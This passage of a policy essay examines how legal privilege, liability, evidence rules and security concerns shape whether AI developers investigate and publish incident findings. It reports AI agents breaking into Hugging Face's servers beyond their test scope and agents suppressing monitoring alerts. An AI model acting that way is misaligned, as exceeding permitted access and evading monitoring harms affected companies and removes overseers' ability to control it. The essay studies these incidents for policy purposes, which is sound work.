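| Experian, 2017 | Lawyers received the full report, and the response team a redacted one | Yes |
| Capital One, 2020 | The existing security firm did the same work under lawyers | No |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | Two inquiries claimed, but only one full report | No |
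| Rutter's, 2021 | Investigators worked closely with IT staff | No |
| FirstEnergy, 2025 | Two law firms investigated alleged bribery | Yes |

FirstEnergy's investigators were trying to establish whether people had broken the law, while a hacked company has to find out how the hacker got in even if nobody sues. An AI developer could face either kind of inquiry. An investigation into why a model broke into another company's systems looks more like Capital One's, and one into whether executives misled a regulator looks more like FirstEnergy's. Results also vary by court. Experian won in California, where several leading AI developers are based and where federal courts don't ask whether litigation was the main motive for writing a document.

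The *Experian* case is worrying for safety because withholding part of the report from the company's response team helped Experian keep it from the plaintiffs. The judge reasoned that if the report had mainly been for fixing the problem, the team would have received all of it.

### Why sharing a report can open it to everyone

A company can also lose protection through waiver, usually by sharing the material with outsiders. Disclosing a privileged communication to almost any third party can waive attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose and generally remains unless the company gives the material to an opponent or makes it easy for an opponent to get.

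A company may want to show its lawyers' report to a regulator to earn goodwill, but withhold it from plaintiffs. Lawyers call this selective waiver, and most federal appeals courts reject it. The Eighth Circuit accepted it in 1978, but the Sixth Circuit rejected it in *Columbia/HCA* (2002), even though the government had promised to keep the documents confidential. Courts usually reason that privilege exists to help clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and that a company willing to tell a regulator evidently doesn't need that help. They also dislike letting a company choose which of its opponents may see a document.

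Lawyers limit what they give outsiders in writing. Many brief the FBI by phone. An insurance broker told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers would show insurers slides but refuse to let them keep copies or take photographs. One lawyer noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, often asks for anything a company has given another agency, so even sharing information with a friendly agency can seem risky.

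Outside evaluators such as METR would probably count as third parties too. A developer that gave METR its lawyers' memo could waive attorney-client privilege, although work-product protection might survive if METR agreed to keep the memo confidential. Publishing the memo would waive both. But a developer waives nothing by sharing records that were never privileged, which probably include most model transcripts, so evaluators may find it easier to get transcripts than legal analysis.

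Congress can let companies share privileged material with regulators without waiving privilege. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure requires companies to report certain incidents to the federal government and provides that reporting doesn't waive privilege. American hospitals can also share protected analyses with patient safety organisations without losing the protection. A law on AI incidents could do the same, so developers' fear of waiver isn't a good argument against giving regulators access.

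### What lawyers leave out

Schwarcz and colleagues asked 23 lawyers about investigators' reports. None of the lawyers always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer had commissioned written reports about 75% of the time before the *Capital One* ruling, but now went without them at least 75% of the time.

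Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had good security or little chance of being sued. The worst failures were therefore the least likely to be written up, although people could probably have learned the most from them.

Many lawyers were also wary of written recommendations. One gave the example of an investigator who proposes nine fixes. If the company adopts three and then suffers an attack that one of the other six would have stopped, a plaintiff can use the list to argue negligence. The lawyer preferred to hear the ideas but keep them out of the report. Some lawyers considered such lists boilerplate, or marketing for the forensic firm's other services.

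Omitting written recommendations makes problems harder to fix. Investigators described passing technical advice through lawyers as a game of "telephone". One said it was absurd to read thousands of internet addresses aloud to someone who needed to block them. IT staff also lose a document they could use to persuade managers to pay for repairs, and after a year of staff turnover there may be no record of what the investigators recommended. Hospitals do write down their recommendations, including weak ones, so researchers can grade them.

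The researchers didn't record these interviews, and they chose many participants from law firms on insurers' approved lists, where several of the most restrictive practices were common. They acknowledge that interviews can't show how widespread a practice is or prove what caused it. They also didn't measure whether companies without written reports suffered more attacks. But lawyers, investigators and insurers described much the same practices despite having different interests, and the lawyers had little reason to invent them.

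Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers overestimate the benefit of this secrecy. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits get far enough for plaintiffs to demand documents. They suggest some law firms may emphasise privilege because it keeps them in charge of a profitable business. That may be unfair to a lawyer whose client is in serious legal trouble, since even a small chance of disclosure could be very expensive for the client.

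They propose a new privilege for responses to cyberattacks that wouldn't depend on hiring a lawyer and that a company wouldn't waive by sharing the protected material. In return, companies would have to disclose standard information about what happened, and might have to use an independent system to preserve evidence. American hospitals have a similar bargain, but with a weaker duty to disclose. The proposal would remove the reason for many of the odd arrangements above, though the hospital evidence suggests that protecting an analysis doesn't make it good.

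### Does privilege make people more candid?

In *Upjohn*, the government argued that companies would seek legal advice even without privilege because they feared liability. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that their investigations would then lose "depth and quality". It cited no data, but the reasoning is plausible. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading regulators needs someone to ask hard questions, but may hesitate to start an investigation if its opponents could obtain every answer.

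The Court also quoted its warning in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that without protection for lawyers' papers, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". Schwarcz and colleagues found something similar, although the lawyers they interviewed were responding to unpredictable protection rather than to none. The Court had anticipated this problem too, calling an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all". Goldstein and Kutcher (2025) point out in *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* that the Sixth Circuit stressed the need for "predictable and certain" standards when it ruled for FirstEnergy. Clearer protection could therefore lead to more writing, though not necessarily to more publication.

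The argument that privilege encourages candour is weaker for individual employees, because the privilege belongs to the company. American lawyers usually explain this at the start of an interview, in an "Upjohn warning". The company can later waive the privilege and give the employee's answers to prosecutors, or fire the employee because of them. An engineer therefore has good reason to be careful when talking to the employer's lawyers, and has far less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA or a nurse who talks to England's HSSIB.

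### Two companies that hired lawyers

Companies don't have to keep a lawyer's investigation secret. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Its staff had known of problems with the switch for about a decade. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His report of more than 300 pages became public that June, with some redactions. It named engineers and lawyers, traced what each had known, and described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. GM dismissed 15 employees.

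Plaintiffs then asked for the notes of Valukas's interviews. In January 2015 a federal judge in New York refused, ruling that the notes were protected and that GM hadn't waived that protection by releasing the report. The plaintiffs already had the report and many of GM's internal documents, and could question the witnesses themselves. So a company can publish detailed findings and still protect the interviews behind them, at least if it doesn't try to use the investigation as a defence in court. Even after the report was published, critics objected that a lawyer paid by GM had cleared its top executives, and later in 2015 GM admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from its regulator.

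OpenAI published far less about its leadership crisis. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The law firm WilmerHale then interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a short summary but no full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

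Later litigation revealed allegations behind the "breakdown in trust" that OpenAI's summary had left out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for other directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo doesn't prove the accusation, and it is compatible with OpenAI's summary, but a reader of the summary couldn't have known how serious the allegations were. Helen Toner, another former director, had said publicly in May 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If he did, the claim that safety played no part needed more explanation than OpenAI gave.

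As *Upjohn* allows, Musk's lawyers got the testimony by asking Sutskever what had happened, and they didn't need WilmerHale's notes to do it. But the testimony didn't become public until more than a year and a half after the summary, and it might never have if nobody had sued.

### Separating the engineers' account from the legal advice

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by running two separate inquiries. Engineers would write an unprivileged account of what happened, why, and what the company should change. Lawyers would separately give confidential advice on liability and legal duties. Squire Patton Boggs' *3 Ways to Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) recommends a version of this to hacked companies, mainly to protect the legal advice. Separating the inquiries could also protect the engineers' account from the lawyers' influence. Others could read the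 safety findings, which the Air Force keeps confidential when it runs two inquiries into a crash.

The engineers' investigation must be truly separate from the lawyers' for the privilege claim to survive in court. Proskauer's *Lessons from Wengui v. Clark Hill* explains that Clark Hill lost partly because the lawyers' report was the only comprehensive one and included advice on repairs. An AI developer's engineers would therefore need to produce the full timeline, causes and recommendations themselves. They should start from the logs and transcripts without waiting for the lawyers' conclusions, and the lawyers should use different investigators or ask clearly different questions. The company could then send the engineers' account to regulators, evaluators or the public without waiving privilege over the legal advice, as long as the account didn't draw on that advice.

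None of the practitioners Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed running two inquiries to protect confidentiality, and the lawyers among them mostly thought it expensive and unnecessary. Target ran two mainly because its contracts with the payment-card companies required an independent investigation, and it accepted that plaintiffs could see that one. A developer with no such obligation could skip the engineers' report, or let its lawyers cut it until it was useless.

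The design would probably work best if a law or contract required the engineers' account and specified what it must contain. Lawyers could then no longer advise against writing it. They could still object to its wording, and plaintiffs could still use it, so engineers would need some assurance that they wouldn't be fired for honestly describing a mistake.

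## Does publishing findings increase a developer's legal risk?

On 29 September 2026, less than five weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), much of the complaint's account comes from OpenAI's report and METR's. The complaint quotes OpenAI on how quickly the agents took control of Hugging Face's servers, and METR on agents that recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

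Publishing adds legal risk, though probably less than this case first suggests. OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack itself quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced it. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack in early August, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Both came before the technical report, so the report can't have prompted them.

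A plaintiff could also have obtained many of the same facts through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But a plaintiff has to allege enough facts to reach that stage, and LASST might have struggled to do so without the two reports.

### How a plaintiff can use a published finding

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an opposing party's statements, including those made by its employees about their work and by its authorised spokespeople. If OpenAI writes that on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, someone suing OpenAI can offer that sentence as proof. A party can't use the rule to introduce its own statements, according to teaching materials from Indiana University, so OpenAI would need another way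 to put its claims about improved monitoring before a jury. The LASST suit is in a California court, which applies the state's own, broadly similar rules.

This rule applies less easily to METR's report because METR isn't the defendant. A plaintiff might have to show that OpenAI had adopted METR's conclusions, or call the investigators as witnesses. A developer worried about admissions therefore has a small legal reason to let outsiders write the findings.

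A report on one incident can also be used in a lawsuit over a later one, as evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Negligence depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that more frequent break-ins by AI agents could make each one easier to call foreseeable. OpenAI's timeline already helps plaintiffs this way because it describes warnings in May, June and early July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Other developers are on notice too, so a company that runs a cyber test today without checking its internet connection will find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted the result.

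Computer-crime claims depend even more on what people knew. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the conduct OpenAI described would probably have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had done it. But the Act requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI agent breaks in without being instructed to. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raised the same question about both OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Gone Rogue*. Since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the state's computer-crime law still requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly", so OpenAI's account of the missed alerts may matter more in court than its account of the hack.

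Regulators can use research papers as well as incident reports in cases against developers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to order changes to its practices and make it give up related profits. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He also cited an OpenAI study finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If ordinary safety research becomes evidence of a public nuisance, cautious lawyers may advise researchers to publish less of it.

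The lawsuit also shows that giving findings only to a regulator may not keep them private. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and the complaint's introduction doesn't say how serious those cases were.

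### Rule 407 protects the repair but often not the explanation

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a measure after an accident that would have made the harm less likely, a plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous machine because a jury could treat the repair as an admission of fault. It would also be unfair to judge the company by what it learned only from the accident.

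Courts often treat the explanations in a root-cause analysis differently from the repairs it lists. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, an injured worker's employer had written a report two days after an accident involving railcars. The report summarised the accident, gave the employer's view of the cause, and listed seven corrective actions, such as retraining staff to face the direction of travel. The worker and his employer accepted that Rule 407 didn't bar the report as a whole, and the judge agreed, because investigating an accident doesn't by itself make the next one less likely. The judge ordered the list of corrective actions removed before the jury saw the report, because those actions do make another accident less likely.

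A court that followed this reasoning would divide OpenAI's findings in much the same way. A plaintiff could use the explanation of why staff missed the warnings, but couldn't use the monitoring OpenAI installed afterwards to prove negligence. The plaintiff could still use the monitoring for another purpose, such as rebutting an argument by OpenAI that better monitoring had not been feasible.

Other courts give more protection. Massachusetts has extended its version of the rule to cover the results of a defendant's investigation, according to the state's guide to evidence. In a case against the energy company Chesapeake, Judge Marshall, a federal judge in Arkansas, treated both a safety alert and a post-accident investigation as protected. Under Texas Rule of Evidence 407, by contrast, a manufacturer's written warning to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. A developer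 that publishes nationally therefore has to plan for the least protective court that might hear a case against it.

Rule 407 also wouldn't reassure the lawyers who keep recommendations out of reports on cyberattacks. If a developer ignores a recommended fix and a second incident follows, the rule wouldn't cover the recommendation in a lawsuit over the second incident, because the recommendation came before it. The rule governs only what a court admits as evidence, so it doesn't stop a regulator or a journalist from reading the recommendations.

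### The legal risk of staying silent

Publishing findings can trigger an investor lawsuit if they contradict a developer's earlier assurances, but the developer can reduce that risk by correcting the assurances early. Withholding findings can also create legal risk if it makes the developer's statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that half-truths can support a claim under the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, but pure silence can't. In October 2024 Unisys, an IT company, agreed to pay a $4 million penalty after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already got in. A developer that tells investors its test environments are isolated, without disclosing an escape, could face the same accusation.

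Late notice can cost a company far more than the original failure. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and didn't tell the public for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle the states' claims, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. Sullivan actively concealed the breach, so his case isn't a fair guide to the risk when a company honestly takes a few extra weeks to investigate.

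Developers also have to keep evidence when a lawsuit is likely. Destroying or losing it is called spoliation. If a company deleted electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes the attorneys general instructing OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. An AI developer that routinely deletes transcripts to save storage could breach the duty to keep evidence without intending to hide anything.

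Concealment can also expose a company to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them for fraud, which includes deliberately concealing an important fact to cause injury or deprive someone of their rights. The state's complaint against OpenAI doesn't allege this kind of fraud, but it accuses the company of misleading the public and stonewalling investigators, so OpenAI is now defending itself over both what it published and what it allegedly withheld.

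### Why a developer might choose not to investigate

These risks affect a developer's choices. In a hypothetical case, an investigation would save a developer $4 million, after the cost of the investigation, by preventing repeat failures. Publishing the findings would save ten other developers $1 million each but add $6 million to the first developer's expected payments for legal claims.

| Choice (illustrative, in $ millions) | Developer | Other developers | Claimants | Total |
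|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't investigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate and keep the findings secret | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Investigate and publish | −2 | +10 | +6 | +14 |
| Investigate and publish, with a bar on using the findings in court | +1 | +10 | +3 | +14 |

If the developer can choose freely, it investigates and keeps the findings secret, because it gains $4 million that way and would lose $2 million by publishing. Everyone else would be better off if it published. In principle, the ten other developers could pay it to publish, since publication would bring them $10 million and cost it $6 million relative to secrecy. In practice, they would have to agree on a price before knowing what the findings contained.

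Now suppose a law requires developers to publish any findings. The developer would lose $2 million by investigating and publishing, but nothing extra by not investigating, so it doesn't investigate. It forgoes the $4 million benefit of a confidential investigation, and the other developers still learn nothing.

Penalties for concealment have the same weakness. If hiding findings carries a 20% chance of a $35 million penalty, the expected penalty is $7 million, enough to make secrecy more expensive than publishing. But a developer that never investigates has no findings to hide, so not investigating is still its cheapest option.

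A bar on using the findings in court can change that. In the table, it cuts the added liability from $6 million to $3 million. The developer then gains $1 million from investigating and publishing, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the investigation. Cutting the liability to any amount below $4 million would have the same effect. But the duty to publish is still needed, because without it the developer would gain $4 million by investigating and keeping the findings secret.

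The total is the same in the last two rows because the damages the developer pays go to the victims. Counting the whole $6 million as a loss to society would make secrecy look much better than it is. Legal fees are a real loss, and if they took a third of the $6 million, the claimants would receive $4 million and the total in the third row would fall to $12 million. The table also leaves out the bar's effect on prevention, since a developer that expects to pay less for an incident has less reason to prevent it.

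The size of the added liability matters most, and nobody has measured it for AI. It may be lower than lawyers fear, since claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell after the hospitals began disclosing errors. If it were below $4 million, a publication duty could work without a liability shield.

### What a legal shield could look like

Congress has protected companies that report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, nobody can use a company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency as evidence, or obtain it through discovery, in any court or regulatory proceeding. The same applies to drafts and other records the company created solely to prepare the report. The report is also exempt from freedom of information laws. Governments generally can't take enforcement action against the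 company using information they got only from the report, though they can use it to write rules. The limit on enforcement doesn't apply to an agency that accepts these reports in place of its own required ones.

The agency can pass on anonymised warnings, so other companies can learn from an attack without knowing who suffered it. If a company fails to report, the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting* lets the agency ask for the information and then issue a subpoena.

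This shield would help Hugging Face more than OpenAI, because Congress designed it for companies that suffer attacks. It also covers only reports to the government, so plaintiffs could still quote the same findings if a developer posted them on its website. A law meant to encourage publication would have to protect the published conclusions, as the NTSB's evidence rule does.

Regulators could also reduce penalties. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that find a violation through their own systematic checks, report it promptly and correct it. The agency can still recover whatever they saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

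Research on this policy is mixed. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity for what they reported. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves then improved their compliance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported tended to be minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. A similar policy for AI could produce many reports of harmless near misses and few of serious incidents.

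Many states also created an environmental audit privilege, which keeps a company's review of its own compliance out of court. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993. The federal agency opposed these privileges, and a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that they led companies to audit more. The study's finding is a reason to doubt that a shield would greatly increase the number of AI investigations, although pollution audits are routine, unlike an investigation into an escaped model.

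Reducing regulatory penalties also doesn't protect developers from private lawsuits. If $2 million of the $6 million in the example came from fines and the rest from private claims, waiving the fines would leave the developer with $4 million of added liability and no gain from investigating. A programme proposed for the US Defense Department in 2026 has a similar gap. Its draft promises only that someone who reports an AI incident in good faith won't face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley warns in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that this may be less protection than contractors hoped for.

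A duty to investigate is the most direct way to counter a developer's incentive to remain ignorant. It would force the developer in the example to accept the $2 million loss, and everyone else would benefit. But a developer that expects an investigation to lose it money has an incentive to do it badly, and in hospitals, required analyses can easily end in just a reminder to staff. The duty would probably work better with a shield, which gives the developer less reason to avoid an awkward conclusion.

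### What victims would lose

The obvious objection to a shield is that it takes evidence away from the people the developer harmed. They usually know much less about the failure than the developer, and the developer's admission of a mistake may be their best evidence. A company could also try to shield every damaging document by putting it in the protected report.

The cyber-reporting law partly addresses this by leaving all other records open to discovery. Under a similar law for AI, litigants could still obtain the alerts, transcripts and staff messages from the time. Goldberg Segalla (2021), a law firm that defends companies, similarly distinguishes an investigation's conclusions from its facts when advising on what a court should admit.

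That line is less fair to victims of AI incidents than it sounds, because the right to demand the raw records doesn't help much if you can't pay an expert to read them. Even METR needed expensive AI help to read OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face might be able to afford its own analysis, but a small business whose database an agent had copied probably couldn't.

Publication would reduce this disadvantage even if a court refused to admit the report as evidence. The victim's lawyer could read it, find out which alert mattered, and ask for that alert and the messages about it. Congress could also withdraw the shield from any developer that destroyed or withheld the underlying records, to deter companies from publishing a favourable account and then deleting the evidence against it.

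## When would publication create a security risk?

Attackers can read a published report even if a law keeps it out of court. Developers often cite security when they withhold findings, but they can mean quite different things by it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Publishing a working attack can put the public at risk, whereas revealing Anthropic's computing budget to a competitor mostly hurts Anthropic.

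### Four reasons to withhold a finding

| Reason for withholding | Does the risk fade? | Who can judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed | Usually, once users install a fix | The software's maker, its users and independent security researchers |
| The details would help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon | Slowly or never | Specialists in that danger, often in government |
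| The details would help other developers build more capable models | Often within months, as competitors catch up | Technical experts with no stake in any developer |
| The findings would embarrass the company or reveal ordinary trade secrets | Trade secrets lose value over time, but embarrassment isn't a security risk at all | A regulator or a court |

Information that could enable mass harm justifies the longest secrecy, but it is often only a small part of a report. Suppose a chatbot's filters failed and it gave a user accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The instructions would still be unsafe to publish after the filters were repaired, but investigators could explain why the filters failed, for how long, and how many users got past them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a very large lapse without giving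 any biological details. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for them.

Outsiders have the most trouble judging claims that publication would create a risk by helping competitors. A developer can argue that helping its rivals would endanger everyone, because a faster race leaves less time for safety work. It may sincerely believe this, but its word is weak evidence because it would want to keep the same information secret to protect its revenue even if there were no danger. Ordinary trade secrets are easier to handle because regulators already have rules for them, like the one that lets the NTSB publish commercial information needed to explain a crash.

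### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Security researchers have an established practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it before the public learns the details.

1. The finder privately sends the maker a description of the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is. If many companies' products share it, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
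3. The finder sets a deadline for publication. CERT's default is 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.
4. The maker writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. The finder and the maker publish an advisory. Project Zero usually waits 30 days after the fix before giving technical details, so that users have time to install it.
6. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder can publish anyway. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero cuts the deadline to seven days.

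The threat of publication seems to get software flaws fixed sooner. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues compared how quickly software makers fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. On any given day, a maker that hadn't yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

Publication can also attract attacks. In 2006 Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar analysed attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what attackers try. Attacks jumped when a flaw and its fix became public at the same time, then gradually declined. Fixes for flaws that were already public reduced attacks. One likely explanation for the jump is that a fix shows attackers where the flaw is before many users have installed it. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found in 2015 that full public disclosure made attacks start earlier and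 reach more targets, but didn't change their total volume.

Attackers have become much faster since then. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. AI probably explains little of that decline, because the models of the time weren't very good at hacking. But in a 2024 experiment, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues showed how AI could shorten the time further. They asked GPT-4 to exploit 15 known flaws, and it succeeded with 87% of them when given the public descriptions and 7% without them.

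That result suggests withholding a description of a flaw protects people, at least from a model like GPT-4. Newer models can find serious flaws without a description, so secrecy now protects people for less time than it did in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If the companies are right, finders should shorten the repair period, and users will need to install fixes within days.

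The routine works well for the software around a model. OpenAI followed it by privately telling JFrog about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. It works less well for a model's own tendencies, because no patch reliably removes recklessness. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, lists as an open problem how to determine whether a vulnerability or incident generalises. A developer that promised to publish once it had fixed a tendency like recklessness might never have to publish. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but the disclosure policy OpenAI introduced in 2025 left timelines open-ended by default.

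### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had to decide what to publish, as they would after an incident, though this wasn't one because no safeguard had failed.

In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and that both companies will move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

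Coordinated disclosure normally starts with a private message to the software's maker, but here there was no single maker to tell. Every organisation that relies on the affected mathematics has to replace it, and a private notice to all of them would soon be public. Announcing the problem while withholding the method was sensible because it gave organisations a reason to start a long and expensive change without showing anyone how to attack them in the meantime.

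The partial disclosure caused confusion, though. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the same day three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. It adds that the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so bitcoin owners had to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The government could have avoided some of this confusion by agreeing on one description of the danger, which wouldn't have helped attackers.

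Announcing a flaw can also help others find it, even if the details are withheld. In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky and several software companies announced a serious flaw in the internet's address system and released fixes, but planned to hold back the details for a month. Another expert worked out the flaw from what was public, and the details were online within 13 days. The cryptographic weaknesses may be much harder to guess. But the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, so they evidently don't expect the weaknesses to stay secret forever.

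Most of what the companies withheld clearly fits the security reason. The discovery dates fit less well, because a date doesn't help anyone break a code. The dates could show competitors how quickly the unreleased models were improving, or let the public check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as "promptly" as they say. There may be a security reason for withholding them that outsiders can't see, but the statement doesn't give one.

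Anthropic has been more open when less was at stake. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use. Other cryptographers could examine those results, whereas in December the public had to rely on the word of the companies and officials. Britain's cybersecurity agency did provide one outside check, confirming after a briefing from the US that the discovery was real, according to The Record.

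The companies gave no date for publishing their methods. Publishing as soon as they finish their own migration would be too early, because hospitals and small businesses will probably take longer. Some risk might remain even after everyone has migrated. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who has stored intercepted messages could still decrypt them years later.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

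In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the kind of access an investigator would want, though it wasn't investigating an incident. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material, which included measurements from training runs, computing power by area, scores for internal models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

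Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report's redaction statement, Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

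That reason is plausible for at least some of the material. A competitor that knew how Anthropic divides its computing power could skip months of experiments. The benefit would fade as methods changed, so Anthropic could probably release much of the evidence in a year or two without giving anyone an advantage.

The loss to readers was unusually large because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still quite uncertain about it. A trustworthy summary loses little when the evidence is clear, but here the public got METR's interpretation without most of what it would need to form another. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that there are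 no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

In the public version of an earlier report, Anthropic left out information that would have been of little use to competitors. The company wrote in that version, released in August, that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

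Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But it left out an important doubt, and disclosing that doubt wouldn't have helped a rival train a better model. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

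Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in the November report but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full version. Members of Congress don't compete with Anthropic, but they would need technical help to judge ambiguous training data, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

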